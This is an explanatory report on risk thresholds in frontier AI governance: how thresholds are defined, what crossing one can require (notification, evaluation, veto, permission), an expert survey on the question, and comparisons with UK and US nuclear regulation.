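# Risk thresholds that trigger notification, permission or further evaluation

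## What a risk threshold is and what crossing it can require

A risk threshold is a limit, set in advance, on the estimated likelihood and severity of harm. Crossing it makes a stated response compulsory. That response can be a ban or something much milder, such as a report to the company's board, another round of tests, or a wait until a regulator agrees. Nuclear and aviation regulators have used such limits since the 1980s. Frontier AI models are general-purpose models that match or exceed the most capable ones of their time. Their developers began to publish comparable limits in September 2023, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey of twelve company policies by the research organisation METR. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies committed to stating the thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable without adequate safeguards.

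The milder responses leave the decision to people. The details of the threshold and the response determine whether the threshold can still influence what those people decide, and what keeps them from treating the required step as a formality.

### Risk, capability and compute thresholds

In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) define risk as the combination of the likelihood and severity of harm, and a risk threshold as a limit on how much estimated risk is acceptable. In their example from US aviation, the likelihood of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing must not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. They suggest a limit of the same form for AI, under which the probability that cybercriminals use a system to cause a given amount of economic damage must not rise by more than a given number of percentage points. They do not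 propose values for either number, and no AI company appeared to have set them when the paper was written.

One way to fill them in is to calculate expected harm. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, do this for each route by which an attacker might cause damage:

*expected harm per year = attempts per year × chance that an attempt succeeds × harm per success*

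The risk that AI adds is the expected harm with AI minus the expected harm without it, summed over all routes to harm. Suppose, with invented numbers, that criminals make 1,000 attempts a year, 2% succeed and each success costs $5 million, so the expected harm is $100 million a year. If an AI model raises the attempts to 1,200 and the success rate to 3%, the expected harm rises to $180 million a year. The added $80 million would cross a threshold of $50 million a year in added harm.

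Anterola and colleagues then multiply the added harm by a factor that depends on how the developer releases the model. The factor is 1 when the public can use the model through the developer's servers, lower when only selected customers can, and possibly higher when anyone can download the model and strip out its safeguards. In the example, a factor of 0.5 reduces the added harm to $40 million, which is under the limit, without any change to the model. The method's inputs are weak. The paper's figures for cyberattacks are its authors' illustrative guesses, and for biological weapons they found the evidence too thin to support any number.

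A capability threshold is a level of model ability used in place of a direct estimate of risk. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for testing and releasing models, has a "High" threshold for biology and chemistry. As METR quotes it, a model reaches this threshold if it can give novices meaningfully more help in creating known biological or chemical threats than the tools available in 2021. Testers can check this without estimating how many novices would try to create such threats.

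A compute threshold is cruder still. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps), and its provider must then evaluate the model, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. Developers can easily measure computation and forecast it before training begins, but it is a poor indicator of danger. The Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), a brief from an industry association, notes that a compute limit can miss small models with harmful capabilities and overload evaluators with large harmless ones. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) likewise treats computing power as a precise basis for regulation but warns against tying a rule to one particular way of using that power. Koessler and colleagues would therefore use compute only as a first filter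 for choosing which models to examine more closely.

Most AI companies base their thresholds on capabilities. METR found capability thresholds in nine of the twelve policies it compared in December 2025. The Frontier Model Forum describes this choice as a compromise because capabilities are closer to harm than computation is and easier to measure than risk. Risk is hard to measure because AI has caused few large accidents from which to calculate a rate, a general-purpose model has too many uses to list, and the knowledge needed is split between companies, which know what their models can do, and governments, which have intelligence on who might misuse them.

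The companies' capability thresholds leave out the likelihood of harm. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, object that such thresholds mainly capture the possibility of harm and often neglect outside conditions, such as the number and skill of attackers. Ignoring likelihood can make a threshold too lax, but Koessler and colleagues add that it can also make one too strict, because attackers may have no access to the model or society may have strengthened its defences.

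The choice also affects when a threshold takes effect. Google DeepMind's cyber threshold of September 2025 refers to "additional expected harm at severe scale", while OpenAI's High threshold for cyber describes what a model can do. Anterola and colleagues observe that a model could cross OpenAI's threshold without crossing Google DeepMind's.

### What a crossing can require

In the simplest arrangement, a company whose risk estimate exceeds the threshold must bring the risk back below it before going ahead, however it chooses. Koessler and colleagues, who think thresholds should inform decisions without settling them, list several alternatives that leave the outcome open. The table lists these in rough order of how much freedom the company loses, with a bare record at one end and a no-go rule at the other.

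| Response | Who acts | What they learn | What they can stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record the crossing | The developer's staff | That a result passed the limit | Nothing |
| Notify the board | Management tells the directors | The result and management's plans | Any company activity, if the directors step in |
| Notify a regulator | The company tells the authority | The result and whatever else the duty covers | Only what its existing legal powers reach |
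| Run in-depth evaluations | The developer's testers | Whether the first result holds, and how harm could come about | Nothing themselves; the activity waits only if the rule says so |
| Bring in external evaluators | People who do not work for the developer | As much as their access allows | Nothing themselves, though they can contradict the developer |
| Allow a veto | The board or a regulator | The company's plan, before it takes effect | The activity, if they object in time |
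| Require permission | The board or a regulator | The company's case, plus any answers they demand first | The activity, by refusing or by not answering |
| Forbid | Whoever wrote the rule | Nothing new; they decided beforehand | The activity, for as long as the risk stays above the limit |

A duty to notify does not give anyone new power to act, so its value depends on who is notified. A company's board delegates authority to managers and can take it back. The board can overrule or dismiss a chief executive who wants to release a model, and managers have no such power over the board. However, directors owe their legal duties mainly to the company, so even a well-informed board may accept a risk that falls on outsiders.

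A regulator can compare a company's result with government intelligence about potential attackers and weak points in society, which the company does not have. US Executive Order 14110 required companies developing models above 10²⁶ operations to notify the government before development and later report the results of red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its flaws. The timing of a notification matters as much as who receives it, because a regulator that learns of a result after the model's release can only use it to decide how to respond.

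In-depth evaluation makes sense when the first test uses few resources but is imprecise. The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) describes companies that use two limits in sequence. When a model reaches a worrying capability, the company assesses it more rigorously. The company then compares the residual risk, which is the risk that remains after safeguards are in place, with a separate limit that governs deployment or further training. A developer whose model crosses the capability limit must therefore find out more before deciding whether to proceed, although crossing that limit does not show that a release would be dangerous.

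A company that must halt or explain itself when its risk estimate exceeds a threshold has an incentive to produce a lower estimate. Koessler and colleagues note that because risk estimates are uncertain, the company can do so "with an added veneer of plausibility". They therefore propose that companies bring in external assessors or break the estimate into parts. For example, different people might each judge one stage of a biological attack (the idea, the acquisition of material, production, release), so that nobody can easily steer the total. External evaluation helps only if the evaluators have enough access to the model to disagree with its developer.

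### Veto and permission

Koessler and colleagues mention both a regulator that may veto a decision and one whose permission is required beforehand. Either regulator can stop the activity by objecting, but if the regulator doesn't respond, the activity can go ahead only under the veto rule.

Suppose a developer plans to release a model on 1 April and reports on 1 March that the model has crossed a threshold. The regulator is short of staff and never replies. If the regulator has only a veto, the release goes ahead on 1 April, even if the model is dangerous. If the developer needs permission, it has to wait until the regulator agrees, which can hold up a harmless model. A law that requires permission but treats an unanswered application as approved after thirty days in effect gives the regulator a veto.

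British nuclear law contains something close to both a permission requirement and a power to stop work. Nobody may install or operate a nuclear installation without a licence from the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), the national regulator, as the consultation draft of ONR's *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2026) sets out. A plant therefore stays unbuilt unless ONR grants a licence. ONR can also serve a prohibition notice on an activity that is already under way and would continue if ONR did nothing.

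The rules also differ in who has the burden of proof. A condition of the standard licence requires the operator to produce an adequate safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that its operations are safe. ONR's inspectors can judge the safety case inadequate without proving that the plant is dangerous. A regulator that can only veto an activity usually has to find the problem itself before the activity starts.

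### Two thresholds, three bands

A single threshold divides activities into those that need a response and those that do not. Two thresholds allow a regulator to forbid the riskiest activities, leave the least risky alone and attach conditions to the rest.

The British version grew out of a public inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station. According to the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the workplace safety regulator, Sir Frank Layfield recommended in his 1986 report that HSE publish guidelines on tolerable levels of risk, and wrote that public opinion should underlie the evaluation. HSE's 1992 document defined three regions of risk. According to HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, risk in the middle region is tolerable only if it is "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP.

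For a member of the public near a nuclear plant, Koessler and colleagues give these figures, for each year that a plant runs:

- a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 is unacceptable;
- a risk below 1 in 1,000,000 is broadly acceptable;
- between the two, the ALARP rule applies.

The top of the middle band is a hundred times its bottom, and an operator inside it must do more than stay below the upper limit. It must keep reducing the risk until the next improvement would take effort and expense grossly out of proportion to its benefit. The courts describe weighing the amount of risk against the money, time and trouble needed to reduce it, and HSE quotes a judgment that requires the party that creates the risk to show a "gross disproportion" between them.

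ONR's *Risk-informed regulatory decision-making* (2024) gives no formula for deciding when the cost of a safety measure is grossly disproportionate to its benefit. ONR judges case by case, and for high risks it starts from a factor of 10, which comes from evidence to the Sizewell inquiry. On that factor, an operator would have to install a device that averts £1 million worth of harm unless it cost more than about £10 million. Koessler and colleagues report common complaints that ALARP is vague, encourages excessive caution and stifles innovation. Its defenders value the steady pressure to improve, which a single fixed threshold does not provide.

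Where to draw the two lines is a choice about how much risk a society will accept, and societies choose differently. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey of limits for accidents that kill 1,000 people. British authorities considered a yearly chance of one in a million acceptable for the transport of dangerous substances, while Swiss authorities set the corresponding limit for fixed installations and tunnels at one in a hundred billion.

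A regulator could make an activity in the middle band conditional on notice to a named body or on further information, rather than on ALARP. Each response in the table would then fit naturally between "go ahead" and "stop". Using the nuclear numbers for AI is harder to justify. ONR does not apply its own risk framework to security decisions, because an "intelligent adversary" plans ahead and does not lend itself to numerical estimates as many safety problems do. It relies instead on qualitative judgements about threats, targets and consequences. Many of the thresholds that AI companies have set, especially those for biological weapons and cyberattacks, concern such adversaries.

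## The 2024 proposal and what experts thought of it

In June 2024 Koessler and colleagues, three researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), proposed that AI companies set risk thresholds but not base their decisions solely on them. Crossing a threshold would lead to one of the milder responses, such as notice, a veto or further evaluation. They argued that a limit fixed in advance is useful because it binds people, but that AI risk estimates are too unreliable for such a limit to be completely binding.

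### Why set a limit and still leave room for judgement

Suppose a company estimates that its new model has a 2 in 10,000 chance per year of contributing to a catastrophe. Without a threshold, nobody has to act on that estimate, and managers who have already announced a release date can call the risk acceptable without lying. If the company had written down a limit of 1 in 10,000 before anyone knew the estimate, the managers would have to act on the result or explain why they were departing from their own rule.

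Stating limits in terms of harm also lets a company compare different dangers on one scale. If it describes each danger only by what the model can do, it might unknowingly tolerate a much higher chance of a deadly biological attack than of an equally deadly cyberattack.

Koessler and colleagues distinguish direct and indirect uses of risk thresholds. In a direct use, the company estimates a model's risk and compares it with the highest risk it would accept when deciding whether to continue development or release the model. In an indirect use, the company starts from that limit and works back through the steps by which harm could occur. It looks for the level of capability at which the risk would reach the limit, given its safeguards. That level becomes its capability threshold, and testers check new models against it.

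The earlier invented example of cybercrime illustrates the indirect use. Without AI, 2% of the criminals' attempts succeed and the harm is $100 million a year. The company will accept at most $50 million a year in added harm. If the number of attempts and the harm from each success stay the same, the success rate can rise to 3% before the harm reaches $150 million. The company therefore sets its capability threshold at the test score where it expects a model to raise the success rate to 3%.

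With the indirect route, a mistake in the original calculation carries over to every model the company tests against the threshold, and it may go unnoticed because the tests themselves work as intended.

Koessler and colleagues recommend that companies define risk thresholds, use them to help set capability thresholds, and then base decisions mainly on the capability thresholds. If risk estimates become more reliable, companies could use risk thresholds more directly in their decisions. They also argue that regulators should explore risk thresholds, since regulators are ultimately the most legitimate bodies to decide how much risk the public should bear.

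Each listed response to crossing a risk threshold makes up for a weakness in the risk estimate. Further evaluation improves the estimate, while notification, a veto or a permission requirement brings in someone who has less to gain from the release than the managers do.

### How much a crossing tells the company

Much depends on the quality of the estimate. In an invented example, the threshold is a risk of 1 in 10,000 a year and the company's estimate is 2 in 10,000. The company is 90% confident that the true risk is between 0.2 and 20 in 10,000, a factor of 10 either way. The uncertainty is lognormal (the logarithm of the risk follows a bell curve). The estimate is the median, so the true risk is as likely to be above it as below it.

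On a bell curve, 90% of the probability lies within 1.645 standard deviations of the centre. This gives the standard deviation of the logarithm, and from it the distance between the estimate and the threshold:

*standard deviation = ln(10) ÷ 1.645 ≈ 1.40*

*distance = ln(2 ÷ 1) ÷ 1.40 ≈ 0.50 standard deviations*

*chance that the true risk exceeds the threshold = Φ(0.50) ≈ 69%*

Φ is the share of a bell curve that lies below a given point. The threshold is half a standard deviation below the estimate, so about 69% of the curve lies above the threshold. If further evaluation narrows the interval to a factor of 2 either way and the estimate doesn't change, the interval runs from 1 to 4 in 10,000. Its lower end is then at the threshold, and the chance that the true risk exceeds the threshold rises to 95%.

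The table adds the mirror case, in which the estimate is half the threshold. All risks are per 10,000 per year.

| Estimate | 90% interval | Chance that the true risk exceeds 1 | Average risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.2 to 20 | 69% | 5.3 |
| 2 | 1 to 4 | 95% | 2.2 |
| 0.5 | 0.05 to 5 | 31% | 1.3 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 to 1 | 5% | 0.55 |

With the wide interval, a ban would stop a model whose risk is actually below the limit in 31% of such cases. This is the case for further evaluation, but an evaluation is useful only if it could change the decision, and here it could. If the first interval honestly describes what the company knows, there is about a 30% chance that the better evaluation will bring the estimate below the threshold. (The evaluation reduces the variance from 1.40² to 0.42², so the new estimate's logarithm has a standard deviation of √(1.96 − 0.18) ≈ 1.33 around the old one, and Φ(−0.69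 ÷ 1.33) ≈ 30%.)

The opposite case is a bigger problem for the proposal. A model with a median estimate of 0.5 in 10,000 triggers no response, although there is a 31% chance that its true risk exceeds the limit. Its average, shown in the last column, is over the limit because a lognormal distribution has a long tail of high risks. A threshold rule therefore has to state whether the median or the average counts. Otherwise, a company that reports its median would pass while a company with identical evidence that reports its average would not.

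*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) recommends a safety margin to allow for uncertain estimates. To be 95% confident that the true risk is below 1 in 10,000, the company in the example would need an estimate of 1 in 100,000 with the wide interval, but only 1 in 20,000 with the narrow one. The margin rewards better testing, because a company that reduces its uncertainty can release models with higher risk estimates.

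An uncertainty of a factor of 10 either way is plausible for estimates of AI risk. Anterola and colleagues base their cyber calculation on an estimate that cybercrime causes about $500 billion of damage a year worldwide, with a 90% interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. That harm is already happening, and several surveys have tried to measure it. A new model's effect on attackers is much harder to observe, and the interval around it could easily be wider. That interval could also be wrong, and a company that claims its estimate is accurate to within a factor of 2 when its evidence supports only a factor of 10 will be far too confident, whether the estimate is too high or too low.

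### Objections to responses short of a ban

A company with a reason to produce a low estimate may need very little manipulation to get one. In the invented example, suppose the estimate of 2 in 10,000 is the product of four probabilities, one for each stage of an attack. Lowering each by 16% brings the result just below 1 in 10,000, since 0.84⁴ is slightly less than one half. A reviewer could hardly call a 16% change unreasonable when the uncertainty spans a factor of 10 either way.

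Koessler and colleagues propose that different people judge each stage, so no single analyst can do this deliberately. But four employees who each lean slightly towards the answer their employer wants will produce the same result without planning to, so some of the judges need to come from outside the company. These outside judges also need to see the evidence, but Anterola and colleagues point out that companies often rely on proprietary internal tests, which makes it hard for third parties to verify whether a model has crossed a threshold.

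A milder response reduces the temptation to hide a result that crosses a threshold. If the consequence is two more weeks of testing, the company gains little by hiding the result, whereas a ban could mean losing the whole model. This is an advantage of graded responses, but it shrinks as the response becomes more demanding. A permission requirement with no deadline can hurt a company nearly as much as a ban.

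Critics can also object that a mild response may become a formality. The board and the regulator may file the reports they receive without acting on them, and evaluators may run tests after managers have fixed the release date. The stronger items on Koessler and colleagues' list partly address this objection, because a board or regulator with a veto can act on what it learns. Even thorough evaluations are a formality if no result would delay the release, so the company can state beforehand which results would.

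Later proposals try to make notification harder to neglect. In August 2026 Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a US advocacy group, published a blueprint for a federal law that would hold every covered developer's published safety framework to minimum standards (ARI, 2026). In ARI's example, a fictional developer called Unicorn must list its capability thresholds and the points at which it has to notify the government. A regulator reviews and approves the list, and a named officer is responsible for carrying it out. Unicorn therefore can't wait until it sees a test result to decide whether it is worth reporting, though the government still has to do something useful with the notice.

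The hardest objection to answer is that discretion allows the excuses that thresholds were supposed to rule out. If a company can cross its limit, inform its board and proceed, managers who want to release the model need only persuade directors who probably want the same thing. The managers can say that the estimate is too cautious, that a competitor has already released something similar, or that the limit was badly chosen.

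Part of the reply is that a ban also leaves room for discretion, but moves it into the risk estimate, where it is harder to see. Under a strict rule, a company that wants to proceed has to argue that the risk is 0.9 in 10,000, and analysts debate assumptions that few other people understand. Under the graded rule, it can admit that the risk is 2 in 10,000 and defend its decision to proceed. The threshold still requires it to make that defense to a particular person at a particular time, with the number on record. This helps only if that person can refuse and doesn't share the company's interest, which is a reason to prefer a regulator's agreement to a board's when the risks fall on outsiders.

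A framework can also combine the two approaches. Meta's safety framework, as quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), committed the company to stop development if a model would "uniquely enable" one of the framework's catastrophic scenarios and Meta could not mitigate the risk. Below that critical threshold, Meta would weigh risks against benefits. Such a rule limits discretion to the less dangerous cases, but the company still judges for itself whether its mitigations are good enough.

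Letting officials decide without any threshold is worse in this respect. ARI complains that the Trump administration is "regularly preventing frontier model releases based on unspecified criteria". Without stated criteria, developers can't tell beforehand what will hold up a release, and the public can't tell whether officials are treating companies alike.

### The expert survey

GovAI and the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, surveyed experts on these questions between mid-September and mid-October 2024. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) reports the results. They invited 379 people, most of them from the OECD's network of AI experts, and 166 took part. Respondents rated 98 statements on a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree).

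The table gives the average ratings for what a company should do after crossing each type of threshold. In the survey, a capability threshold takes account of safeguards as well as abilities, while a red line is a capability that is unacceptable whatever the safeguards. A dash means the questionnaire had no such statement.

| Response | Risk threshold | Capability threshold | Red line | Compute threshold |
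|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scrutinise or assess the system further | 1.49 | – | – | 0.97 |
| Add safeguards | – | 1.23 | – | – |
| Notify the board | – | 1.20 | 1.38 | – |
| Notify an independent public body | – | 1.16 | 1.35 | 0.79 |
| Notify the government | – | 1.04 | 1.26 | 0.65 |
| Prepare a safety case | – | 0.97 | – | – |
| Pause development and deployment | – | 0.83, if safeguards are inadequate | 1.27 | – |

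Further scrutiny after a system crosses a risk threshold had the third-highest rating of all 98 statements. Strict rules, such as a ban on deploying any system over the threshold, divided or puzzled people more. The statement on strict rules said that, because risk estimates are unreliable, crossing a threshold should *not* be part of a strict decision rule. Its average rating was 0.00, which doesn't directly measure support for a ban. A respondent might have opposed strict rules for some other reason, or might have thought the estimates unreliable and wanted a strict rule anyway. The result shows neither general support for Koessler and colleagues' argument against strict rules nor general rejection of it.

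The experts favoured notification after a capability threshold is crossed, but they also favoured a pause when safeguards fall short. For red lines, they rated a pause about the same as notifying the government. This is unsurprising, because a red line is by definition a capability that no safeguard would make acceptable.

Respondents were less favourable to the 2024 proposal on the choice between direct and indirect uses. Koessler and colleagues recommend relying mainly on the indirect use for now, which is to set capability thresholds using risk thresholds. Respondents gave this only 0.56, compared with 1.22 for using risk thresholds to inform deployment decisions. They did share the worry behind the recommendation, and gave 1.23 to the statement that the lack of reliable estimation methods makes risk thresholds hard to set and evaluate. They were even more concerned that companies might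 play down risks to stay below a threshold (1.44).

Private-sector respondents were much less supportive than others of notifying an independent public body when a capability threshold is reached. They averaged 0.5, against 1.33 for everyone else (a difference of 0.83 points, with a confidence interval from 0.31 to 1.35), though both groups favored notification on average. The gap was similar for deriving capability thresholds from risk thresholds, where the private sector averaged −0.08 and the others 0.70. This second gap matters for the indirect use of risk thresholds because companies would do the deriving.

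These results are suggestive at best. Only 116 people finished the survey, and about a fifth of respondents worked in the private sector, so the 0.5 averages about 25 people's answers. The private sector here also includes consultancies and technology firms that do not build frontier models. Most rows of the table differ too little to support a ranking. Schuett and colleagues add that respondents may have understood the key terms differently, and that the survey never asked whether thresholds are a suitable tool, which may have implied that they are.

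The survey is also not independent of the proposal. Schuett is an author of both, Anderljung is among the respondents who agreed to be named, and Koessler and colleagues' paper came out of the same project. Most importantly, the questionnaire had no statement about a veto or a permission requirement. The survey is therefore good evidence that experts want companies to report and investigate threshold crossings, but it provides no evidence about whether they think anyone should have the power to object.

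Forty-five people took part in an accompanying public consultation on what should be required of systems above a threshold. Fifteen suggested continuous monitoring and testing, thirteen suggested accountability and liability requirements, and five wanted mandatory third-party evaluation through licensing or certification.

### Replies and proposals since 2024

At the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025, the UK AI Security Institute and the OECD's AI unit brought together people from AI companies, the EU AI Office, and the nuclear and aviation industries to discuss thresholds for AI. Some participants doubted that AI could have numerical limits like those for aircraft, partly because the systems keep changing. Others replied that nuclear power was also new when people began to discuss thresholds for it. In their summary, the organisers listed questions that were still open, including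 what to do after a threshold is crossed and how to make thresholds harder to game.

*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) proposes improving the estimates with Bayesian networks, which break a risk into linked events and recalculate its probability as new evidence arrives. For example, if an evaluation shows that a model is good at finding software flaws, the estimated probability of each later step that depends on finding one rises. The paper describes setting a threshold as the start of a governance process, "not its conclusion". Its decision points include speeding up work on safeguards, as well as restricting deployment and halting development, the severe responses that the 2024 proposal treats with caution.

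The expected-harm calculation that Anterola and colleagues published in July 2026 is a form of the indirect use, and they state that it does not determine release decisions. They do not use expected harm for AI systems that automate AI research, because such systems could make many different dangers worse. For these systems, they propose measuring how fast AI is progressing, establishing the usual trend and checking whether a new model departs from it. A company could apply such a threshold without estimating the probability of any catastrophe, but it would learn little about how much harm to expect if a model crossed the threshold.

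Companies have mostly not adopted the numerical limits needed to use risk thresholds directly. In September 2026, more than two years after the proposal, *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* described existing threshold definitions as largely qualitative, based on capabilities, or both.

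## US nuclear plants: estimated risk decides how closely the regulator looks

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses and inspects nuclear power plants in the United States, has long used numerical risk limits of a kind that most AI companies have not set. It estimates how much a change or a fault adds to the risk of an accident. The estimate helps determine whether an operator needs permission for the change, and how many inspectors the NRC sends after the fault. The estimate alone almost never determines whether a plant may keep running.

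### How engineers estimate the chance of core damage

Nuclear fuel keeps producing heat after a reactor shuts down, so the core, which holds the fuel, must stay covered with water. The white paper in the NRC's *Staff Requirements* memorandum (1999) defines core damage frequency as the estimated yearly rate of accidents that uncover the core with no imminent prospect of reflooding it. A related measure, large early release frequency, includes only the accidents that release a significant amount of radioactive material before people nearby can evacuate.

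Core damage is so rare that engineers can't measure its rate directly. They calculate it with a probabilistic risk assessment, in which they work out what can go wrong, how likely it is and what the consequences would be. They start with an event that disturbs the plant, trace the further failures needed to damage the core, and multiply the probabilities.

A hypothetical plant loses grid power once every 25 years on average, or 0.04 times a year. It has two emergency generators, each of which fails to run one time in ten. If both fail, the crew has a nine in ten chance of restoring power before the core is uncovered.

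*core damage frequency = 0.04 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 4 in 100,000 per year*

A real assessment adds up many such sequences, with better equipment than in this example. Fires inside the plant contribute significantly to the risk at current US reactors, according to King (2026), in *Recommendations to Revise the Reactor Oversight Process Baseline Inspection Program*, a paper that the NRC's executive director for operations sent to the commissioners.

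The multiplication assumes that the generators fail independently. If both burn fuel from one tank, and there is a 1 in 100 chance that bad fuel stops them both, the frequency roughly doubles to 8 in 100,000. An analyst who overlooked the shared tank would report about half the true risk.

### Risk-informed and risk-based regulation

In the white paper, the NRC distinguishes risk-based decisions, which rest solely on the numerical results of a risk assessment, from risk-informed decisions, in which the regulator also considers other factors, such as operating experience and engineering judgement. The Commission declined to endorse the risk-based approach because it would have relied on risk assessments more heavily than was practicable for reactors, given uncertainties "such as completeness", meaning that an assessment may miss a hazard, as with the overlooked fuel tank. The Commission still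 accepted calculations that show compliance with fixed criteria, such as limits on radiation dose.

One of the other factors is defence in depth, which means providing successive safeguards so that safety never depends wholly on one. Suppose the operator of the invented plant proposes to replace its two generators with one more reliable generator that fails only one time in a hundred. The calculated core damage frequency would stay at 4 in 100,000. An NRC reviewer could still insist on two generators, because the plant would have no backup if the estimate for the new generator were wrong.

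History also explains the choice. Nobody had systematically quantified the probabilities of reactor accidents until the Reactor Safety Study of 1975, and in 1999 most NRC rules still prescribed equipment and margins for a fixed list of assumed accidents. The NRC kept those rules and added risk estimates to them. Koessler and colleagues later took a similar position on AI, also because they doubted the estimates. But an AI company that distrusts its estimate has few older engineering rules to fall back on.

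### Changes that need no permission

Operators change their plants too often for the NRC to review every new pump or procedure. Its regulation 10 CFR 50.59 lets an operator make a change without prior approval unless the change affects the technical specifications in the licence or meets any of a list of criteria. The criteria in the eCFR, the online edition of the federal regulations, include "more than a minimal increase" in the frequency of an accident already covered by the plant's safety analysis, and a similar increase in the likelihood that safety equipment malfunctions. Others cover worse consequences and new kinds of accident. If a change meets any of these criteria, the operator must get permission, through a licence amendment, before making it.

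The regulation does not define "minimal" with a number. The NRC added the word in a revision published in the Federal Register (1999). Before then, any increase in probability or consequences required an amendment. The older wording was clearer, but it required amendments even for changes that made no practical difference to safety.

The operator applies the test itself. According to NRC guidance (2001), it must write down why it did not need approval, keep that evaluation on file, and send the NRC a brief summary of its changes at least every 24 months, so the NRC may learn of a change up to two years after the operator makes it. The main protection against a self-serving answer is that inspectors can later read the evaluation and find a violation.

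### How the NRC weighs a requested increase in risk

Some operators ask for a licence amendment that would raise the plant's risk slightly, usually to save money or gain flexibility. They support the request with a risk assessment. The NRC's Regulatory Guide 1.174 describes how the agency's staff respond to risk increases of different sizes.

| Increase in core damage frequency, per year | How the NRC treats the request |
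|---|---|
| Below 1 in 1,000,000 | Considers it even without a figure for the plant's total risk, unless there are signs that the total is well above 1 in 10,000 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 to 1 in 100,000 | Considers it only if the plant's total is below 1 in 10,000 |
| Above 1 in 100,000 | Does not normally consider it |

Suppose the operator of the invented plant wants to take one generator out of service for three more days of maintenance each year. With only one generator left, core damage frequency rises from 4 in 100,000 to 4 in 10,000, an increase of 3.6 in 10,000. Three days is 3/365 of a year, so the change adds about 3 in 1,000,000. That falls in the middle row, and the plant's total is low enough for the NRC to consider the change. The NRC would not normally allow the same change at a plant whose total was already 2 in 10,000.

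A small estimated increase in risk is necessary for approval but not sufficient. The change must also comply with existing rules (unless the operator is asking for an exemption), preserve defence in depth, keep adequate safety margins and come with a plan to monitor its effects. Reviewers look more closely as a result approaches the edge of a band, so operators gain less from lowering an estimate slightly to fall just inside. Operators also cannot easily split a large increase into small ones, because the NRC's draft guide (1997) required the cumulative effect of successive changes to be small as well. Ten changes of 0.9 in 1,000,000 would each pass as very small, but together they would add 9 in 1,000,000, close to the top of the middle band.

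### Colours, columns and extra inspections

Since April 2000 the NRC has supervised operating reactors through its Reactor Oversight Process. King writes that people viewed the previous system as inconsistent, highly subjective and opaque. The new system was meant to tie the regulator's attention to the safety significance of inspectors' findings.

When inspectors find a failing by the operator, NRC analysts give it a colour. For faults in equipment that protects the core, the colour depends on how much the fault added to the probability of core damage while it lasted:

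- green: less than 1 in 1,000,000;
- white: from 1 in 1,000,000 to 1 in 100,000;
- yellow: from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000;
- red: more than 1 in 10,000.

Suppose a maintenance error disables one of the invented plant's generators and nobody notices for a month. While the generator is out, the yearly frequency is higher by 3.6 in 10,000.

*added probability = 3.6 in 10,000 per year × 1/12 of a year = 3 in 100,000*

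That is a yellow finding, even if the grid never failed that month and the generator was never needed. The same error can get a different colour depending on how long it lasts.

| Time the generator was out | Added probability of core damage | Colour |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | Just under 1 in 1,000,000 | Green |
| 3 days | 3 in 1,000,000 | White |
| 1 month | 3 in 100,000 | Yellow |
| 4 months | 1.2 in 10,000 | Red |

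Operators and the NRC can therefore disagree about when a fault began as well as how serious it was. The NRC uses other criteria for weaknesses in a plant's guarding or evacuation plans, because these have no obvious core damage frequency.

Every quarter the NRC combines the colours of its findings with those of performance indicators that plant owners report, such as the number of unplanned shutdowns. It then places each reactor in one of the five columns of its Action Matrix. *Reactor Performance* (2024), by the anti-nuclear group Beyond Nuclear, lists every reactor's column from 2000 to 2023 and describes how responsibility moves from the NRC's regional offices to its headquarters as performance gets worse. The entries below are simplified.

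| Column | Typical cause | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Everything green | Routine ("baseline") inspection only |
| 2 | One or two white results | A short extra inspection of the cause, and a meeting with regional managers |
| 3 | One yellow result, or several white ones in one area | A broader extra inspection, and a meeting with the head of the regional office |
| 4 | One red result, or several yellow ones | A large team inspection, and meetings with the agency's most senior officials |
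| 5 | Performance that the NRC judges unacceptable | An order that keeps the plant shut |

The NRC's brochure *Reactor Oversight Process* (2016) describes the matrix's responses as "consistent, predictable, and understandable". That is largely fair for columns 1 to 4, where a colour leads to a known inspection and staff need approval from the top of the agency to depart from the matrix. A reactor enters column 5 only if officials conclude that they no longer have confidence in the operator; no single colour is enough to put it there. The risk estimate therefore almost determines how much scrutiny a plant gets, but officials decide whether to close it, after seeing the results of several inspections.

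### A red finding at Browns Ferry

The Browns Ferry plant in Alabama belongs to the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a federally owned utility. On 23 October 2010, operators preparing to refuel Unit 1 tried to start one of two loops that cool the reactor, but a valve failed to open. In an accident, the same valve would have to open to let cooling water into the core.

The NRC told TVA on 9 February 2011 that the finding was likely to be worse than green. At a conference in early April, TVA argued that the valve had a manufacturing defect and would have opened in a few more moments (*Browns Ferry red flag will intensify scrutiny* and a companion article, both in the Times Free Press). The NRC disagreed. In a letter of 10 May, it attributed the failure to inadequate design control and maintenance and issued a final finding of red (NRC, 2011). This was the fifth red finding in the country in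 a decade.

Fire was the main reason for the colour. The NRC's slides, *Browns Ferry Nuclear 95003 Part 1 Inspection Public Exit Meeting* (2011), cite TVA's plan for coping with fires and certain fire scenarios in which neither cooling loop would have been available. A broken valve that looked tolerable on its own was much more serious when combined with a fire. A risk assessment can reveal such combinations, which a simple equipment check would miss.

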